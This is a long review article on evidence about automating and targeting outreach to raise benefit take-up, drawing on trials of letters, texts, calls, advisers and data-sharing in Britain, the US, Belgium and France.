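# Automation that increases benefit take-up: the evidence

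## What benefit take-up is and which steps can be automated

Benefit take-up is the extent to which people who qualify for a public benefit receive it. Non-take-up covers everyone who qualifies but goes without, whatever the reason. In the United States, about 15 million people who qualified for free or subsidised health insurance were uninsured in 2022, according to *Can We Automate the Safety Net?*, a guest post by Gabriel Scheffler, Ariel Jurow Kleiman and Andrew Hammond on public-administration scholar Don Moynihan's newsletter. Some 7 million eligible Americans a year miss out on SNAP, the main food assistance programme. Another 5 million leave about $7 billion unclaimed in the Earned Income Tax Credit (EITC), a payment through the tax system to people on low earnings.

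Most of these programmes pay only people who apply, but governments often hold much of the information a claim requires, such as wages, pensions, other benefits and the ages of children. An agency can use those records to find people who seem to be missing out, fill in their forms, or pay them without a form. Agencies and nonprofits have recently begun to try AI assistants that answer questions about benefits. Automation has also cut off people who qualified, so each scheme's effect on take-up needs to be measured, which is harder than it looks.

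### The take-up rate

The formula is simple:

take-up rate = eligible recipients ÷ (eligible recipients + eligible non-recipients)

Suppose 1,000 households in a town qualify for a benefit and 620 of them receive it. The take-up rate is 620 ÷ 1,000, or 62%. Statisticians also calculate take-up by value. If the 620 households get £80 a week on average and the other 380 are each missing £40, households receive £49,600 of a possible £64,800 a week, or 77%. The rate by value is higher here because the households not receiving the benefit are entitled to less.

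The number of people receiving a benefit comes from payment records. The number who are eligible has to be estimated, because no agency keeps a register of people who could claim and do not. The UK Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) explains in *Background information and methodology for financial year ending 2024* (2025) how its statisticians do this for Pension Credit, which tops up the incomes of poorer pensioners. They start from a survey of more than 16,000 households that covers income and savings. They run the answers through a computer model of the benefit rules to see who should qualify, then link the respondents to payment records to see who already receives the benefit. Anyone who qualifies in the model and has no payment on record counts as an eligible non-recipient, and the statisticians scale the result up to the whole population.

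Each stage adds error. Only 32% of the eligible households in the survey's sample took part. Even after some corrections, the survey found 29% fewer households on Pension Credit than appear in the payment records. If it misses recipients on that scale, it may also miss non-recipients, and DWP acknowledges that scaling up the sample cannot correct for this. The survey also leaves out care homes. The published confidence intervals cover only sampling error.

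Using records alone avoids the small sample but leaves out some of the information needed to judge eligibility. DWP's *Analysis of households potentially eligible for Pension Credit* (2025) combines data on nearly every pensioner household in Great Britain with tax and pension records. Those records don't include savings, which count in the means test, so the method wrongly treats some people with savings as eligible, especially in affluent areas. Missing data on housing costs has the opposite effect, causing it to miss some people who are eligible. DWP warns against using these figures to derive a national take-up rate. An automated system that paid people based on these records would also pay some whose savings make them ineligible.

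The EITC shows most clearly how much the choice of denominator can matter. The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) publishes two national rates for tax year 2022 in *EITC participation rates by state*, 80.8% based on one Census Bureau survey and 78%, the official figure, based on another. By either measure, about a fifth of eligible people did not receive the credit. A separate IRS estimate, which covers only people who filed a tax return, found that 470,000 taxpayers missed some or all of the credit, equal to 2% of those who claimed it. Leaving out non-filers therefore hides most of the problem. The Tax Law Center at NYU Law's *Access Oriented Performance Measurement for Refundable Tax Credits* (2023) notes that households that file no return are absent from the agency's own data, which also makes them hard to reach through any scheme that relies on it.

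Wrongly enrolled people distort the rate too, because DWP treats everyone on the benefit as eligible. If the agency in the example town also pays 80 households that do not qualify, the measured rate becomes 700 ÷ 1,080, or 65%. If a new automatic scheme then enrols another 100 ineligible households, the measured rate rises to 68%, even though no eligible household is better off.

### Recent figures

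Pension Credit reached 62% of eligible pensioners in the 2023/24 tax year, down from 65% the year before, according to Credit Connect's *Up to £2.5bn Pension Credit goes unclaimed by 950,000 eligible families* (2025). Take-up fell despite a government advertising campaign that had run since April 2022. DWP has since published estimates for the following year, which a minister mentioned in UK Parliament's *Pensioners* (2026). DWP's *Income-related benefits* gives no rate for Universal Credit, the main benefit for people of working age, because the department cannot yet produce one.

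SNAP has much higher take-up. The Food and Nutrition Service, which oversees the programme, put participation at 88% of eligible people in fiscal year 2022, the highest in nearly 50 years of estimates. Nearly all eligible households below the poverty line took part, compared with about half of those above it.

Scotland has the widest spread in take-up within one system. The Scottish Government's *Take-up Rates of Scottish Benefits* (2025) gives 94% for the Scottish Child Payment in 2024-25 and 97% for the School Age Payment, a grant paid automatically to families already on the Scottish Child Payment. Take-up of Job Start Payment, for young people starting work, was 19%. Automation doesn't explain the whole difference, because families have to apply for the Scottish Child Payment and it still reaches 94%. One form covers all five family payments, and parents hear about them through nurseries,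 schools and health services.

### Why eligible people go without

Researchers usually say that eligible people don't claim benefits because they lack information, the process takes too much effort, or claiming carries a stigma. Daigneault, Ouimet and colleagues (2025), in *How effective are behavioral interventions to increase the take-up of social benefits?*, call these learning, compliance and psychological costs. Each implies a different kind of automation.

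If people do not know they qualify, messaging the right households should lead many of them to claim, and the records need only be good enough to find them. There is some evidence that pensioners lack this knowledge. DWP commissioned interviews because take-up had barely moved, and published them as *Pension Credit journeys* (2026). A consultant who summarised them in Actuarial Post's *Pension Credit applications down by 36 percent* said many eligible pensioners assume that owning a home or having savings may rule them out. The interviews cannot show how common that belief is.

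If effort is the obstacle, shortening or removing the form should work better than sending a message. People should also put up with more hassle for more money, and they seem to. In the records analysis, DWP found that 30% of households due less than £5 a week were on Pension Credit, against 86% of those due more than £150. Some economists take patterns like this as a sign that hurdles usefully screen out people who value the benefit little. But differences in who hears about the benefit could also explain the pattern. Over half of the households on Pension Credit (56%) also received Housing Benefit, compared with 13% of those missing out, so they had more contact with the system and more chances to hear about Pension Credit. Large sums also go unclaimed. About 263,000 households were each missing at least £50 a week, and together they accounted for around 72% of the unclaimed money, though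 some of them presumably have savings that the records lack.

Messages are likely to help least when stigma keeps people from claiming, since a letter does little for someone who knows about the benefit but is ashamed to ask for it. Paying people without requiring a claim removes the need to ask, but if the stigma of receiving the benefit is strong, some people will probably opt out even when enrolment is automatic.

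In *The Take Up of Social Benefits*, a 2004 review of research on the US and Britain, Currie judged that practical barriers are probably much more important than stigma, though she doubted that anyone could devise a decisive test. She also concluded that removing one barrier often achieves little because the others remain. If she is right, tools that fix a single step should have modest effects, and automatic enrolment, which removes most steps at once, should have large ones.

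### One household, from first hearing to renewal

A mother of two in the United States might qualify for Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes, after her employer cuts her hours. Scheffler and his co-authors describe the steps in such a claim, and eligible people drop out at every one.

An eligible person first has to learn that the programme exists and might cover her. If she already receives SNAP, the state has her address and income on file and can text or write to her. This targeted outreach helps only with the first step.

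Next she has to apply. The agency can send her a form with her name, children and wages already filled in, which she corrects and signs. An AI assistant can explain a question on the form to her, or look up a rule for the caseworker who is helping her. If the assistant makes a mistake, she gets bad advice and may be unable to spot it.

Then she has to prove what she has written, with payslips and perhaps an interview or confirmation from her employer. The agency can check wage records electronically instead if they are recent enough, but often they are not. "You can't automate things you don't know," one expert told Scheffler and colleagues. If she doesn't send a document in time, the agency may turn her down for that reason alone, which is called a procedural denial.

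The agency can also award a benefit without a claim. In automatic enrolment, it identifies her from records and signs her up, usually leaving her free to opt out. States already use SNAP and school-meals data to enrol many children in Summer EBT, which helps families buy food when schools are closed, so her two children could receive it without her filling in anything.

Some months later she has to show that she still qualifies. If the renewal letter goes to an old address, she can lose her cover while still eligible and reapply a few weeks later, a pattern known as churn. With automatic renewal, the agency checks the records it can access and extends her cover without asking her for forms.

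With a message, a pre-filled form or an assistant, the person still has to make the claim. Automatic enrolment and automatic renewal change what happens if the person does nothing, so accurate records matter far more.

### Two kinds of error

An agency makes a wrongful exclusion when it refuses or removes someone who qualifies for a benefit, and a wrongful award when it enrols or keeps someone who does not. Wrongful exclusions include denials of eligible people on procedural grounds, for which Indiana's automated welfare system became notorious in the late 2000s.

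In 2023, the UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP, 2024) used Housing Benefit data to identify pensioner households that appeared to be missing out on Pension Credit, and wrote to 2,409 of them. Of the 713 that claimed, only 267 (37.4%) qualified. If the department had automatically paid everyone on the list, at least 446 of the awards would have been wrong. Because it sent letters instead, these errors led only to unsuccessful applications.

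DWP then tightened its criteria based on those claims. Among households that met the stricter test, 195 of 259 claims succeeded, or about three in four. But the stricter list left out 72 households whose circumstances had changed after the letters went out and who qualified by the time they claimed. Including fewer ineligible households tends to mean leaving out more eligible ones, and a take-up rate alone doesn't show how an agency has balanced the two errors.

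### What different studies can establish

In a randomized trial, people are chosen at random to get the letter or the help, so any difference in enrolment beyond what luck would produce is the effect of the intervention. DWP instead wrote to households in ten local authority areas and compared them with households elsewhere, without randomizing, so differences between the areas could be mistaken for an effect of the letter.

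Daigneault and colleagues restricted their review to randomized field experiments to get the most rigorous evidence. They found 35 studies testing 93 interventions, mostly on large US programmes, and judged them too varied to pool into one average. Even a sound trial measures only the intervention it tested. In one of these studies, text reminders with remote advisers for students at 745 US high schools produced no significant change in applications for student aid. A Texas version that tied the texts to the schools' own counsellors raised completed applications by 4 to 5 percentage points.

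Agencies seldom assign legal entitlements by lottery, so randomised trials mostly test messages and help with forms. To study automatic enrolment, researchers rely more on natural experiments, in which a rule change affects some people and not others, as when Massachusetts suspended automatic enrolment in health insurance. Natural experiments can show causal effects at full scale, but only on the assumption that the two groups would otherwise have changed in the same way, which is always open to argument.

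A before-and-after count shows how many people a scheme enrolled, but not how many would have enrolled anyway. In November 2022 Scotland began to pay its Early Learning Payment automatically to families on the Scottish Child Payment. The Scottish Government estimates that take-up of the grant was 87% in both 2021-22 and 2022-23, and says that automation contributed to the stability. It may have, but take-up could also have stayed the same if automation had mostly reached families who were going to apply.

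## Trials of letters, texts and calls to people identified in records

Targeted outreach is easier to test than automatic payment. An agency that cannot contact everyone at once can choose at random which households to contact first. Claims among the households still waiting then give a fair measure of how many people would have claimed without a message.

Agencies everywhere follow much the same process. The agency matches the records of two or more programmes, estimates from them who qualifies for a benefit, and removes the people who already receive it. It contacts the rest by letter, text, email or phone. Over the following weeks it checks its claims records for those people. It counts awards as well as applications, because a message also prompts some people who don't qualify to apply. South Korea searches records in a similar way to find households in crisis.

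### Belgian letters about health charges

Belgian law requires this kind of matching for one benefit, Increased Reimbursement. It cuts poorer households' health care costs by an average of €150 to €250 a year and brings discounts on energy and public transport. Some people get it automatically because they receive other benefits, but others have to apply and pass an income test. Under a 2014 decree, health insurers sent the tax authority a list of members without the benefit, the tax authority marked those whose 2013 income fell below the limit, and the insurers had to contact those it had marked.

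Van Gestel and Goedemé (2022), in *Improving Take-Up by Reaching Out to Potential Beneficiaries*, worked with Belgium's largest health insurer, which covers about 40% of the population. They randomly assigned 55,407 households to one of six mailings over 18 months, then compared the first three groups with the last three, which the insurer had not yet contacted. Each mailing contained a short letter and a flyer listing what the benefit was worth and which documents to bring to a local office. Some households also got an email or a reminder call.

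Take-up among the households contacted was 10 to 15 percentage points higher than in the control group, or three to four times the control group's rate. Half of those who applied did so within 36 days.

To find out who responded to the letter, the researchers have to separate them from people who would have applied anyway. In the first mailing, take-up was roughly 20%, against 5% in the control group, so about a quarter of the people who took up the benefit after being sent a letter would have done so without it. Because the letters were assigned at random, this quarter should resemble the people in the control group who took up the benefit. The researchers can therefore use the average age of those people, for instance, to work out the average age of the other three-quarters from the overall figure.

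People who claimed because of the letter were about nine years older than those who would have claimed anyway, and had spent less on health care. Households that did not take up the benefit even after a letter were younger and larger, and used even less health care. They may have decided that the saving was not worth a trip to the office. But the insurer could not tell which of them qualified, so some were probably ineligible.

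The letters also led more people who failed the income test to apply. About 80% of applications in the control group succeeded, compared with 70% in the groups that got letters. Around 30% of the first group to get letters applied, so there were about nine unsuccessful applications for every 100 households contacted. The income data were almost two years old when the first letters went out, and Van Gestel and Goedemé recommend using newer data and sending letters sooner after receiving it.

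### Tax credits in the United States

Researchers often cite an earlier American experiment, run with the IRS and published by Saurabh Bhargava and Day Manoli in 2015, as evidence that letters work. It covered 35,050 taxpayers who appeared to have missed the EITC and had not responded to a first notice. A second letter led to more claims, and simpler letters that made the amount of money prominent led to more still. Wording meant to reduce stigma did not help. These people had already filed a tax return, though, so they had little left to do to claim the credit.

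People who do not file tax returns have been harder to persuade to claim. In *Increasing Take-Up of the Earned Income Tax Credit*, Linos, Ramesh and colleagues (2020) tested messages encouraging people in California to claim the credit, and found no evidence that the messages increased filing or claiming.

Some of the same researchers tried again during the pandemic, when much more money was available. The government had automatically sent stimulus payments and an expanded Child Tax Credit to people who had recently filed a tax return. Poorer families with children could miss over $3,000 on average if they had not filed. Linos, Lasky-Fink and colleagues ran four randomized experiments with California's social services department, covering 542,804 households in total, and published the results in PNAS in September 2025 as *Interventions to Bolster Benefits Take-Up*.

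The department started with households on the state's food and cash assistance programmes, whose incomes were probably low enough to qualify. The researchers matched these households to state tax records to find "previous non-filers", people who had not appeared on a recent return. They then varied how actively the state contacted people, how it worded the messages and how narrowly it targeted them.

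| Experiment | Households | What the researchers compared | Effect on returns submitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded calls, autumn 2021 | 144,125 | A call now or later, with or without a helpline number | Up 0.14 points in a week, from 0.09% |
| Emails, November 2021 | 47,693 | An email now or a week later, in two wordings | Up 1.9 points in a week, from 0.44% |
| Texts, spring 2022 | 292,984 | A text or nothing, in two wordings, for past filers and non-filers | Up 0.48 points on state tax returns, from 68.9% |
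| Live calls, November 2022 | 58,002 | A text with a helpline number, an offer of a call, or a call unless the person declined | Calls up 0.11 points on the helpline text, from 0.76% (could be chance) |

The effects are large relative to the starting rates, but the messages led few additional people to act. The recorded calls produced one or two extra returns per thousand households. The emails appear to have worked much better, but Linos and colleagues warn against ranking the channels because the people, dates and measures differed. The emails went out just before a filing deadline, which may have helped.

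The first two experiments compared groups for one week, after which the next group got its message too, so some of the extra returns may only have come earlier than they otherwise would have. The researchers also counted only returns filed through GetCTC, a simplified website built by the nonprofit Code for America. The measured gains therefore include people who switched to GetCTC from another way of filing and leave out people who got the message and filed elsewhere.

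The text experiment avoids both problems because the researchers could check state tax records for the whole year. The texts led more people to start a return on the website they were directed to, but no more people finished one there. Overall, state filing rose by an estimated 0.48 percentage points, with a standard error of 0.20, so the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.9 points.

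The wording of the messages made little difference. One version stressed that the money already belonged to the recipient, and the other stressed that claiming it had become simpler. The first version did slightly worse than the second by email and slightly better by text. Adding a helpline number to the recorded call led more people to ring the helpline but did not increase filing.

Narrower targeting was not clearly more effective either. Texts raised filing by 0.75 points among previous non-filers and 0.40 points among previous filers, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The tax records also predicted only roughly who would file without a text. In the group that received no text, 55% of those marked as non-filers filed a 2021 return, compared with 74% of previous filers. However, everyone on the list was already receiving food or cash assistance, so even texting the whole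 list was fairly well targeted.

Calling people did not work much better than texting them a phone number. When the state offered a call to anyone who replied "yes", 72 people (0.6%) did. When it promised a call unless the person declined, hardly anyone declined, but a team of about 35 had time to place live calls to only 12,171 households and spoke to 1,072 of them. People promised a call were more likely to start a return, but not significantly more likely to submit one.

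The costs differ far more than the effects. Each extra tax return cost about $0.15 by email, just over $4 by text and $26 by recorded call. In the live-call experiment, each cost $142 with a helpline number alone and $1,062 with proactive calls, according to slightly revised figures in *Increasing the Take-Up of Antipoverty Tax Credits in California* (Linos, Lasky-Fink and colleagues, 2026). Each dollar spent on recorded calls yielded about $58 in benefits, and each dollar spent on emails yielded nearly $8,900. With fixed costs included, the proactive calls generally cost more than they brought in.

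California Policy Lab's *Interventions to Bolster Benefits Take-Up* (2025) estimates that the state would have paid out $4.3 million if it had messaged everyone eligible for each experiment, a figure the researchers consider conservative. The abstract on the paper's web page describes the messages as "resulting in over $4 million disbursed", which reads as though the money was actually paid.

### Why some messages do better

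Differences between the trials could explain why the Belgian letters prompted so many more people to act than the Californian messages did. The Belgian researchers followed households for four to ten months, whereas the Californian comparisons for recorded calls and emails lasted only a week. The tasks also differed, as many of the Californians had to start filing taxes.

In *Leveraging health care settings to strengthen trust in light-touch benefit outreach*, a letter to PNAS about the California study, Guido, Maier and Martin (2026) argue that messages may fail when people do not know or trust the sender. The Belgian letters came from a nonprofit insurer that people already belonged to, which is consistent with this argument, but neither study varied the sender.

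How far along people already are seems to matter too. During the 2015 enrolment season, letters costing $0.55 each went to people already on HealthCare.gov, the US government's insurance marketplace. *Effectiveness of Behaviorally Informed Letters on Health Insurance Marketplace Enrollment* reports that they led to 1,753 extra enrolments at $191 each. Wording did matter in this case, and letters with the phrase "You're almost done" worked best. That phrase would make little sense to someone who has never filed a tax return.

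In *Higher and Lower Intensity Outreach to Increase Enrollment*, a letter followed by phone calls also brought more patients into a Medicaid food programme than a letter alone. The trial had 85 people in each group, too few to estimate the size of the advantage precisely.

### Letters about Pension Credit in Britain

The UK's 2023 letters are a better test of how well records identify eligible people, because officials later assessed the claims. According to *Pension Credit 'Invitation to Claim' Trial* (Yates, Gifford and colleagues, 2024), DWP applied the Pension Credit rules to the income and savings in Housing Benefit records, then removed people already on Pension Credit. This left about 144,500 households across Great Britain, including the 2,409 in ten areas that got letters in July 2023 and a reminder in September.

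The first version of the list was inaccurate. Once the analysts had better data, they concluded that only 708 of the 2,409, or 29%, had qualified when the letters went out. The analysts had missed some State Pension income, partners' pensions and workplace pensions. Some people on the list had a partner who was already claiming Pension Credit for them both.

Fixing those mistakes produced the stricter list, on which three in four claims succeeded. The analysts thought this figure might approach 90% once officials had dealt with unfinished claims. They worked out the stricter rules partly from this trial, so a new mailing would be a fairer test. But 75% of claims also succeeded among households elsewhere that met the same rules and had no letter, which is somewhat reassuring.

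These other households, about 142,000 before the stricter rules were applied, were DWP's non-random comparison group. Among households that met the stricter rules, 27.5% of those who got a letter made a successful claim within about four months, compared with 4.6% of those who did not. Differences between areas would have to be very large to explain most of that gap. Yates and colleagues caution that the letter might not have the same effect in the rest of the country.

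An estimated 211 of the 267 awards would not have happened without the letter. Those 211 awards are worth about £0.51 million a year. Writing to everyone on the national list would raise Pension Credit take-up by only one or two percentage points, because about five in six eligible non-recipients do not get Housing Benefit and so are not on the list.

The letters had the most effect on people who stood to gain least. Households due under £10 a week were 14 times as likely to claim successfully as similar households without a letter. Among those due £100 or more, 22% claimed successfully with a letter and 7% without. People due small amounts rarely claimed unless they got a letter, in which case they claimed about as often as anyone else. This suggests that low take-up of small awards comes partly from people not knowing about them, and not only from people deciding they aren't worth the trouble.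 But everyone in the trial was already on Housing Benefit and had been through a means test, so the form may have put them off less than it would other pensioners.

Even so, most people did not respond. In a 2012 survey that Yates and colleagues cite, 92% of eligible non-recipients said they would apply if they knew they were entitled. In the trial, 37% of the households that met the stricter rules applied. The letter told them only that they might qualify, but the gap is wide enough to suggest that survey answers overstate the effect of information alone.

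Since February 2025, DWP has routinely invited new Housing Benefit claimants who may qualify for Pension Credit to apply for it, according to a ministerial answer in Parallel Parliament's *Pension Credit*.

### British trials without published results

Two later trials could have filled some of the gaps, but neither appears to have published results by early December 2026.

Waters (2024) registered a randomized trial, *Understanding non-take-up of Pension Credit and evaluating strategies to effectively boost it*, for the Institute for Fiscal Studies, an economic research institute. Waters planned to send four versions of a letter to about 9,600 London households that records showed were missing out on Pension Credit. The first gave basic information and an estimate of the money due. Each of the others added one element to test the effects of stigma and trust directly: a statement that most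 eligible people claim, the branding of the charity Age UK, or a reminder that friends and family need not know.

They also rounded the estimated award up to the next £500, so two households due almost the same amount could see different figures. Comparing such households would show whether a higher figure leads more people to claim. In a February 2025 update to the AEA RCT Registry (2025), the researchers reported a sample of about 9,400 households and said that ten boroughs had left one group without a letter until October 2024, so this trial, unlike DWP's, has a true control group.

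The Greater London Authority's *Benefit uptake campaigns* reports that more than 4,200 people claimed Pension Credit after a London letter campaign run with the company Policy in Practice. It gives no comparison group for this figure.

DWP ran the second trial with Age UK and another charity, Independent Age. In September 2025 it wrote to 2,000 pensioners in England, using tax and benefit records to find people who were not on the Housing Benefit list. Tax records do not include savings, so the share of claims that succeeded would show how much that omission matters. DWP's *Fresh drive to boost Pension Credit take-up*, which announced the trial, does not mention a comparison group.

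In February 2026 DWP said it would consider the findings alongside its interviews with pensioners. That autumn, an MP asked what the government had done to raise take-up. The minister mentioned advertising, 660,000 leaflets and work with local partners, but not the trial (UK Parliament, *Pension Credit*, 2026).

### People who do not notice and people who decline

None of these trials can say why a particular household ignored its letter. Some people never took it in, while others read it and decided against claiming. Wang and Ahn (2025), in *Identifying Inattention and Active Choice in Incomplete Social Assistance Takeup*, try to separate the two for WIC, the US nutrition programme for mothers and young children. Their model splits participation into two steps:

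chance of taking part = chance of noticing the programme × chance of choosing it once noticed

Researchers can normally observe only the left-hand side, the participation rate. Wang and Ahn therefore assume that anyone who took part in WIC last month is fully aware of it this month. These people's chance of noticing is 1, so the share who stay shows how many choose the programme. Families must also prove their eligibility again from time to time, and the drop in participation at that point measures how much the paperwork deters people.

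In their data, 96.1% of participants stay from one month to the next, and 94.4% do so even when they have to prove eligibility again. Only 4.0% of eligible households outside the programme join in a given month. If joining takes about as much effort as renewing, and people outside WIC like it as much as those inside, about 94% of those outside would join if they noticed the programme. That would mean only about 4% notice it in a given month (4.0 ÷ 94.4).

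That is too crude, because people who have joined a programme probably value it more than people who have not. Wang and Ahn's full model allows for differences between households, including unrecorded ones, and is fitted to monthly histories of 2,991 eligible households. They find that having a baby raises participation mostly by making families notice WIC. This effect is equivalent to an extra $53.68 in benefits, compared with $11.38 for the effect on choosing whether to participate. A message timed around a birth would therefore reach people when they are already paying attention.

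The model also helps explain the results of a project in Vermont in 2016 and 2017. Clinics reminded some families who had recently left WIC that they probably still qualified, and sent current participants messages about the benefits of staying. The reminders had little effect, but the messages to current participants raised the share who stayed by 8 to 10 percentage points. In Wang and Ahn's simulations, 77% of the gain from these messages comes from attention, because a family that stays this month is still thinking about WIC next month.

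Writing to people before they drop out may be the better choice if the aim is to get as many eligible people as possible onto a programme. But the reminders give recipients more value for each dollar the government spends. A reminder brings back people who wanted the benefit but had stopped thinking about it, whereas increasingly strong persuasion to stay keeps people who value it less and less.

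The result depends on the assumption that current participants are fully aware, though the main estimates barely changed when Wang and Ahn relaxed it for the months in which families had to renew. If joining is harder than renewing, the simplest version of the model will attribute some of the effect of paperwork to inattention, and reminders will look more promising than they are. The Vermont project did not assign its messages at random, so it cannot settle the question. Trials that remove some of the paperwork, or pay people without requiring a claim, more directly test the part of the model that concerns the burden of claiming.

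## Trials of personal help, shorter forms and payment without a claim

Letters and texts leave the whole claim to the people who receive them, but agencies and nonprofits can also do some of the work. They can go through the form with the claimant, cut it down to a single choice, or pay first and ask for a claim afterwards. Researchers have run randomized trials of all three. Each approach removes more work than the one before, so comparing them helps distinguish people who lack information from people deterred by the claim itself.

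### Information and phone help for older Americans

In 2012, 42% of eligible older people in the United States had enrolled in SNAP, compared with 83% of everyone who was eligible. In *Take-up and Targeting*, Finkelstein and Notowidigdo worked with a nonprofit, Benefits Data Trust, to test two ways of raising enrollment among older people in Pennsylvania. They randomly divided 30,000 older people who were probably eligible but not enrolled into three groups. The first group heard nothing, the second was told they were probably eligible, and the third was told the same and offered help with the application.

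Over the next nine months, 6% of the first group enrolled, 11% of the second and 18% of the third. Information therefore raised enrollment by about five people per hundred, and the offer of help added another seven. Benefits Data Trust's *SNAP Take-up and Targeting* describes the help as filling out the application with people over the phone, and reports an average award of $1,300 a year for those who enrolled through the outreach.

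The third group's 18% enrolment rate includes people who never took up the offer, so the phone call probably had a larger effect on those who accepted it. Still, more than four in five people in the group did not enrol. Some of them will not have qualified, because the records showed only that they were probably eligible.

The outreach was less successful at reaching the people who needed the money most. Those who enrolled because of either message had higher net incomes and were in better health than people in the control group who enrolled.

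Economists disagree about whom a difficult application keeps out, and Finkelstein and Notowidigdo set out the two positions in slides from 2018. The older theory holds that a hurdle (an "ordeal", in the jargon) mostly deters people who are relatively well off, so helping with the form brings in people who need the benefit less. Behavioural economists think that poverty and illness use up the attention a form demands, so the form screens out the people the programme is most meant to reach.

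The Pennsylvania results seem to support the older theory, but Finkelstein and Notowidigdo also present evidence that needier people face greater obstacles to making the choice that is best for them. An example shows how both can be true. Suppose one woman is due $30 a month and has decided that the money isn't worth an afternoon of paperwork. An adviser who does the paperwork for her makes her only slightly better off, because she was close to indifferent. Another woman is due $180 a month and wrongly assumes that she would get nothing, so enrolling her is worth nearly the full $180 to her. If needier people tend to make larger mistakes, and outreach mostly brings in the less needy, then it mostly corrects small mistakes. The two economists therefore think that poor targeting reduces the value of this kind of outreach.

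The new enrollees may still have been in need, since they were compared with people who sign up unaided, who may be unusually poor or ill.

### French meetings and an online calculator

Information alone had a clear effect in Pennsylvania but seems to have done much less in France. *Take-up of Social Benefits* (Castell, Gurgand and colleagues, 2025) reports two national experiments there with job seekers who had small unemployment benefits or none. Earlier research had found that 36% of people entitled to France's main out-of-work income benefit did not claim it, nor did 68% of those entitled to the in-work version.

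In the main experiment, in late 2017, the agency that pays family, housing and income benefits invited a random half of about 60,000 job seekers to a meeting with a social worker. The meeting lasted about an hour, in person or by phone. The social worker asked about the household, work and income, and a decision-tree program suggested which of 15 benefits to discuss. Social workers could override its suggestions. They told interviewers that the program helped most with benefits run by other agencies, though they did not use it consistently. They could start applications for their own agency's benefits during the meeting.

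About 21% of the people invited had a meeting. The agency's call centre arranged more than nine in ten of these meetings by phoning people, up to three times each.

Within six months, 26.7% of the control group had received a new benefit, and the figure was 1.74 percentage points higher among those invited. Only 21.3% of those invited attended the meeting. Assuming, as seems reasonable, that the invitation affected take-up only by getting people to the meeting, attending raised the share who received a new benefit by about 8 points (1.74 divided by 0.213), or 29% above what it would otherwise have been. Some invitations came with a leaflet about benefits or with stories meant to reduce stigma. Neither had a detectable effect on take-up, although interviews suggest that people did not remember the leaflets.

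Two details suggest that the help mattered more than the information. First, about half of the meetings covered health benefits, but attending did not measurably increase take-up of these benefits. A different agency runs them, so the social workers could explain how to apply but could not start the application. Where they could start it, the meetings raised take-up by 44% for income benefits and by 21% for family and housing benefits. Second, the effect was larger for benefits with longer forms.

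The other experiment, a year earlier, tested information on its own. The researchers emailed 20,000 job seekers a link to a government website that calculated which benefits they could get and how much, and compared them with 20,000 who got no email. Two-thirds opened the email and 18% completed the calculation straight away, and most of those who completed it qualified for something. Eight months later, the share receiving any benefit was 0.29 points higher in the group that got the email, on a base of 49.4%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

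The 29% gain from the meetings and the 0.29-point effect of the email are not directly comparable. The 29% is the effect on people who attended, counting any new benefit over six months, while the 0.29 points is the effect on everyone who got an email, counting all the benefits they were receiving at one date. Measured the same way as the email, an invitation to a meeting raised take-up by 0.68 points. The email's effect could plausibly be anywhere from a fall of 1 point to a rise of 1.5 points, so Castell and colleagues cannot rule out that the two interventions worked equally well. The evidence from health benefits and longer forms supports their view that effort is the main obstacle more strongly than the calculator result does.

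One possible reason information did more in Pennsylvania is that French job seekers already had a fairly good idea of what they could get. Officials rejected 23% of applications in the Pennsylvania trial, according to Castell and colleagues, while only about 10% failed in the French control group. The meetings did not make the French applications more accurate. Applications from the invited group succeeded slightly less often, and clearly less often for family benefits, as one would expect if help made people more willing to apply when unsure they qualified.

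An earlier American trial, which Castell and colleagues also cite, had results closer to the French ones. Low-income families who got help with the federal student aid form while having their taxes done applied for more aid and received more. Families who got only information did not do significantly better than those who got nothing.

### Who comes to a meeting

The French researchers could see payment amounts only for the 58% of their sample already known to the benefits agency. In this group, the extra claimants the invitations brought in received about €91 a month less than other new claimants, who averaged €158. The estimate is very rough, and the true gap could be anywhere from €317 less to €28 more. But it agrees with the Pennsylvania finding, and both findings would be explained if help with the form makes smaller claims worth making.

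This describes only the one in five people who came to a meeting. Castell and colleagues used the differences between people and between invitations to estimate how much the others would have gained. They predicted how likely each person was to attend from characteristics such as age, past pay and time out of work, and found that the effect of a meeting on income benefits rose as attendance became less likely. They estimated that a meeting would have raised take-up of income benefits by about 19 percentage points among people who stayed away.

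Castell and colleagues compare the 19 points with 7 points among those who attended, but the 7 comes from a simpler method. The model that produced the 19 gives 12.5 for attenders, so the gap is smaller than their comparison suggests. The model also assumes that the effect changes in a straight line. The pattern appeared only for income benefits, where the key estimate was less than two standard errors from zero, so the exact numbers deserve little weight.

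The direction is easier to believe because simpler evidence supports it. Job seekers already known to the agency were more likely to attend and gained less from attending. Social workers told interviewers they were disappointed that the people most in need had not come. Someone who cannot face a benefit form may not be able to face an appointment either, in which case the help tends to go to people who would have managed without it.

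To make appointments easier, the researchers let a random half of those invited choose a phone call. These people were only slightly more likely to attend. The test was weak, though, because phone meetings were so popular that staff also offered them to people in the other half.

Research elsewhere on who gives up is mixed. Castell and colleagues cite a study in Indonesia in which benefits were better targeted when the offices that helped with applications were further away, and one in the United States in which closing Social Security offices led to fewer disability applications from people with stronger claims. Who gives up may depend on the kind of hurdle. A long journey could put off people with jobs, while a complicated form is probably hardest for people who are ill or have little schooling.

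### Passing an application to another agency in Louisiana

Phone advisers and social workers take up a lot of staff time, so some agencies have tried to get part of the same effect with software. Louisiana had good reason to try, because only 41% of eligible people there were on WIC in 2023, compared with 56% nationally and 80% in Vermont. Anyone on SNAP automatically meets the income test for WIC, but separate departments ran the two programs, each with its own application.

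*An Assist in Getting Public Assistance* (Weixler, Valant and colleagues, March 2026) reports a trial built into a pilot website where people could apply for SNAP between March and September 2024. One group of applicants saw nothing extra. A second group learned that they probably qualified for WIC, or for free early childhood education in the New Orleans area, and got a link. A third group got the same information and an invitation to click a button to send the relevant parts of their SNAP application to the other agency.

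Both versions sharply increased applications for WIC, but enrolment rose less. The online application is little more than a form for registering interest, so applications were easier to increase. After the information was sent on, a local clinic still had to contact the applicant, who then had to come to an appointment and prove their identity and income.

The interventions made little difference to enrolment in early education. Parents still had to rank the programmes they wanted and prove that they qualified, and in New Orleans about a third of those who submit a ranking lose their chance of a place because they never finish proving that they qualify. Timing was also a problem, because the pilot website opened only on 13 March and New Orleans usually holds its lottery for places that month, whereas SNAP takes applications all year.

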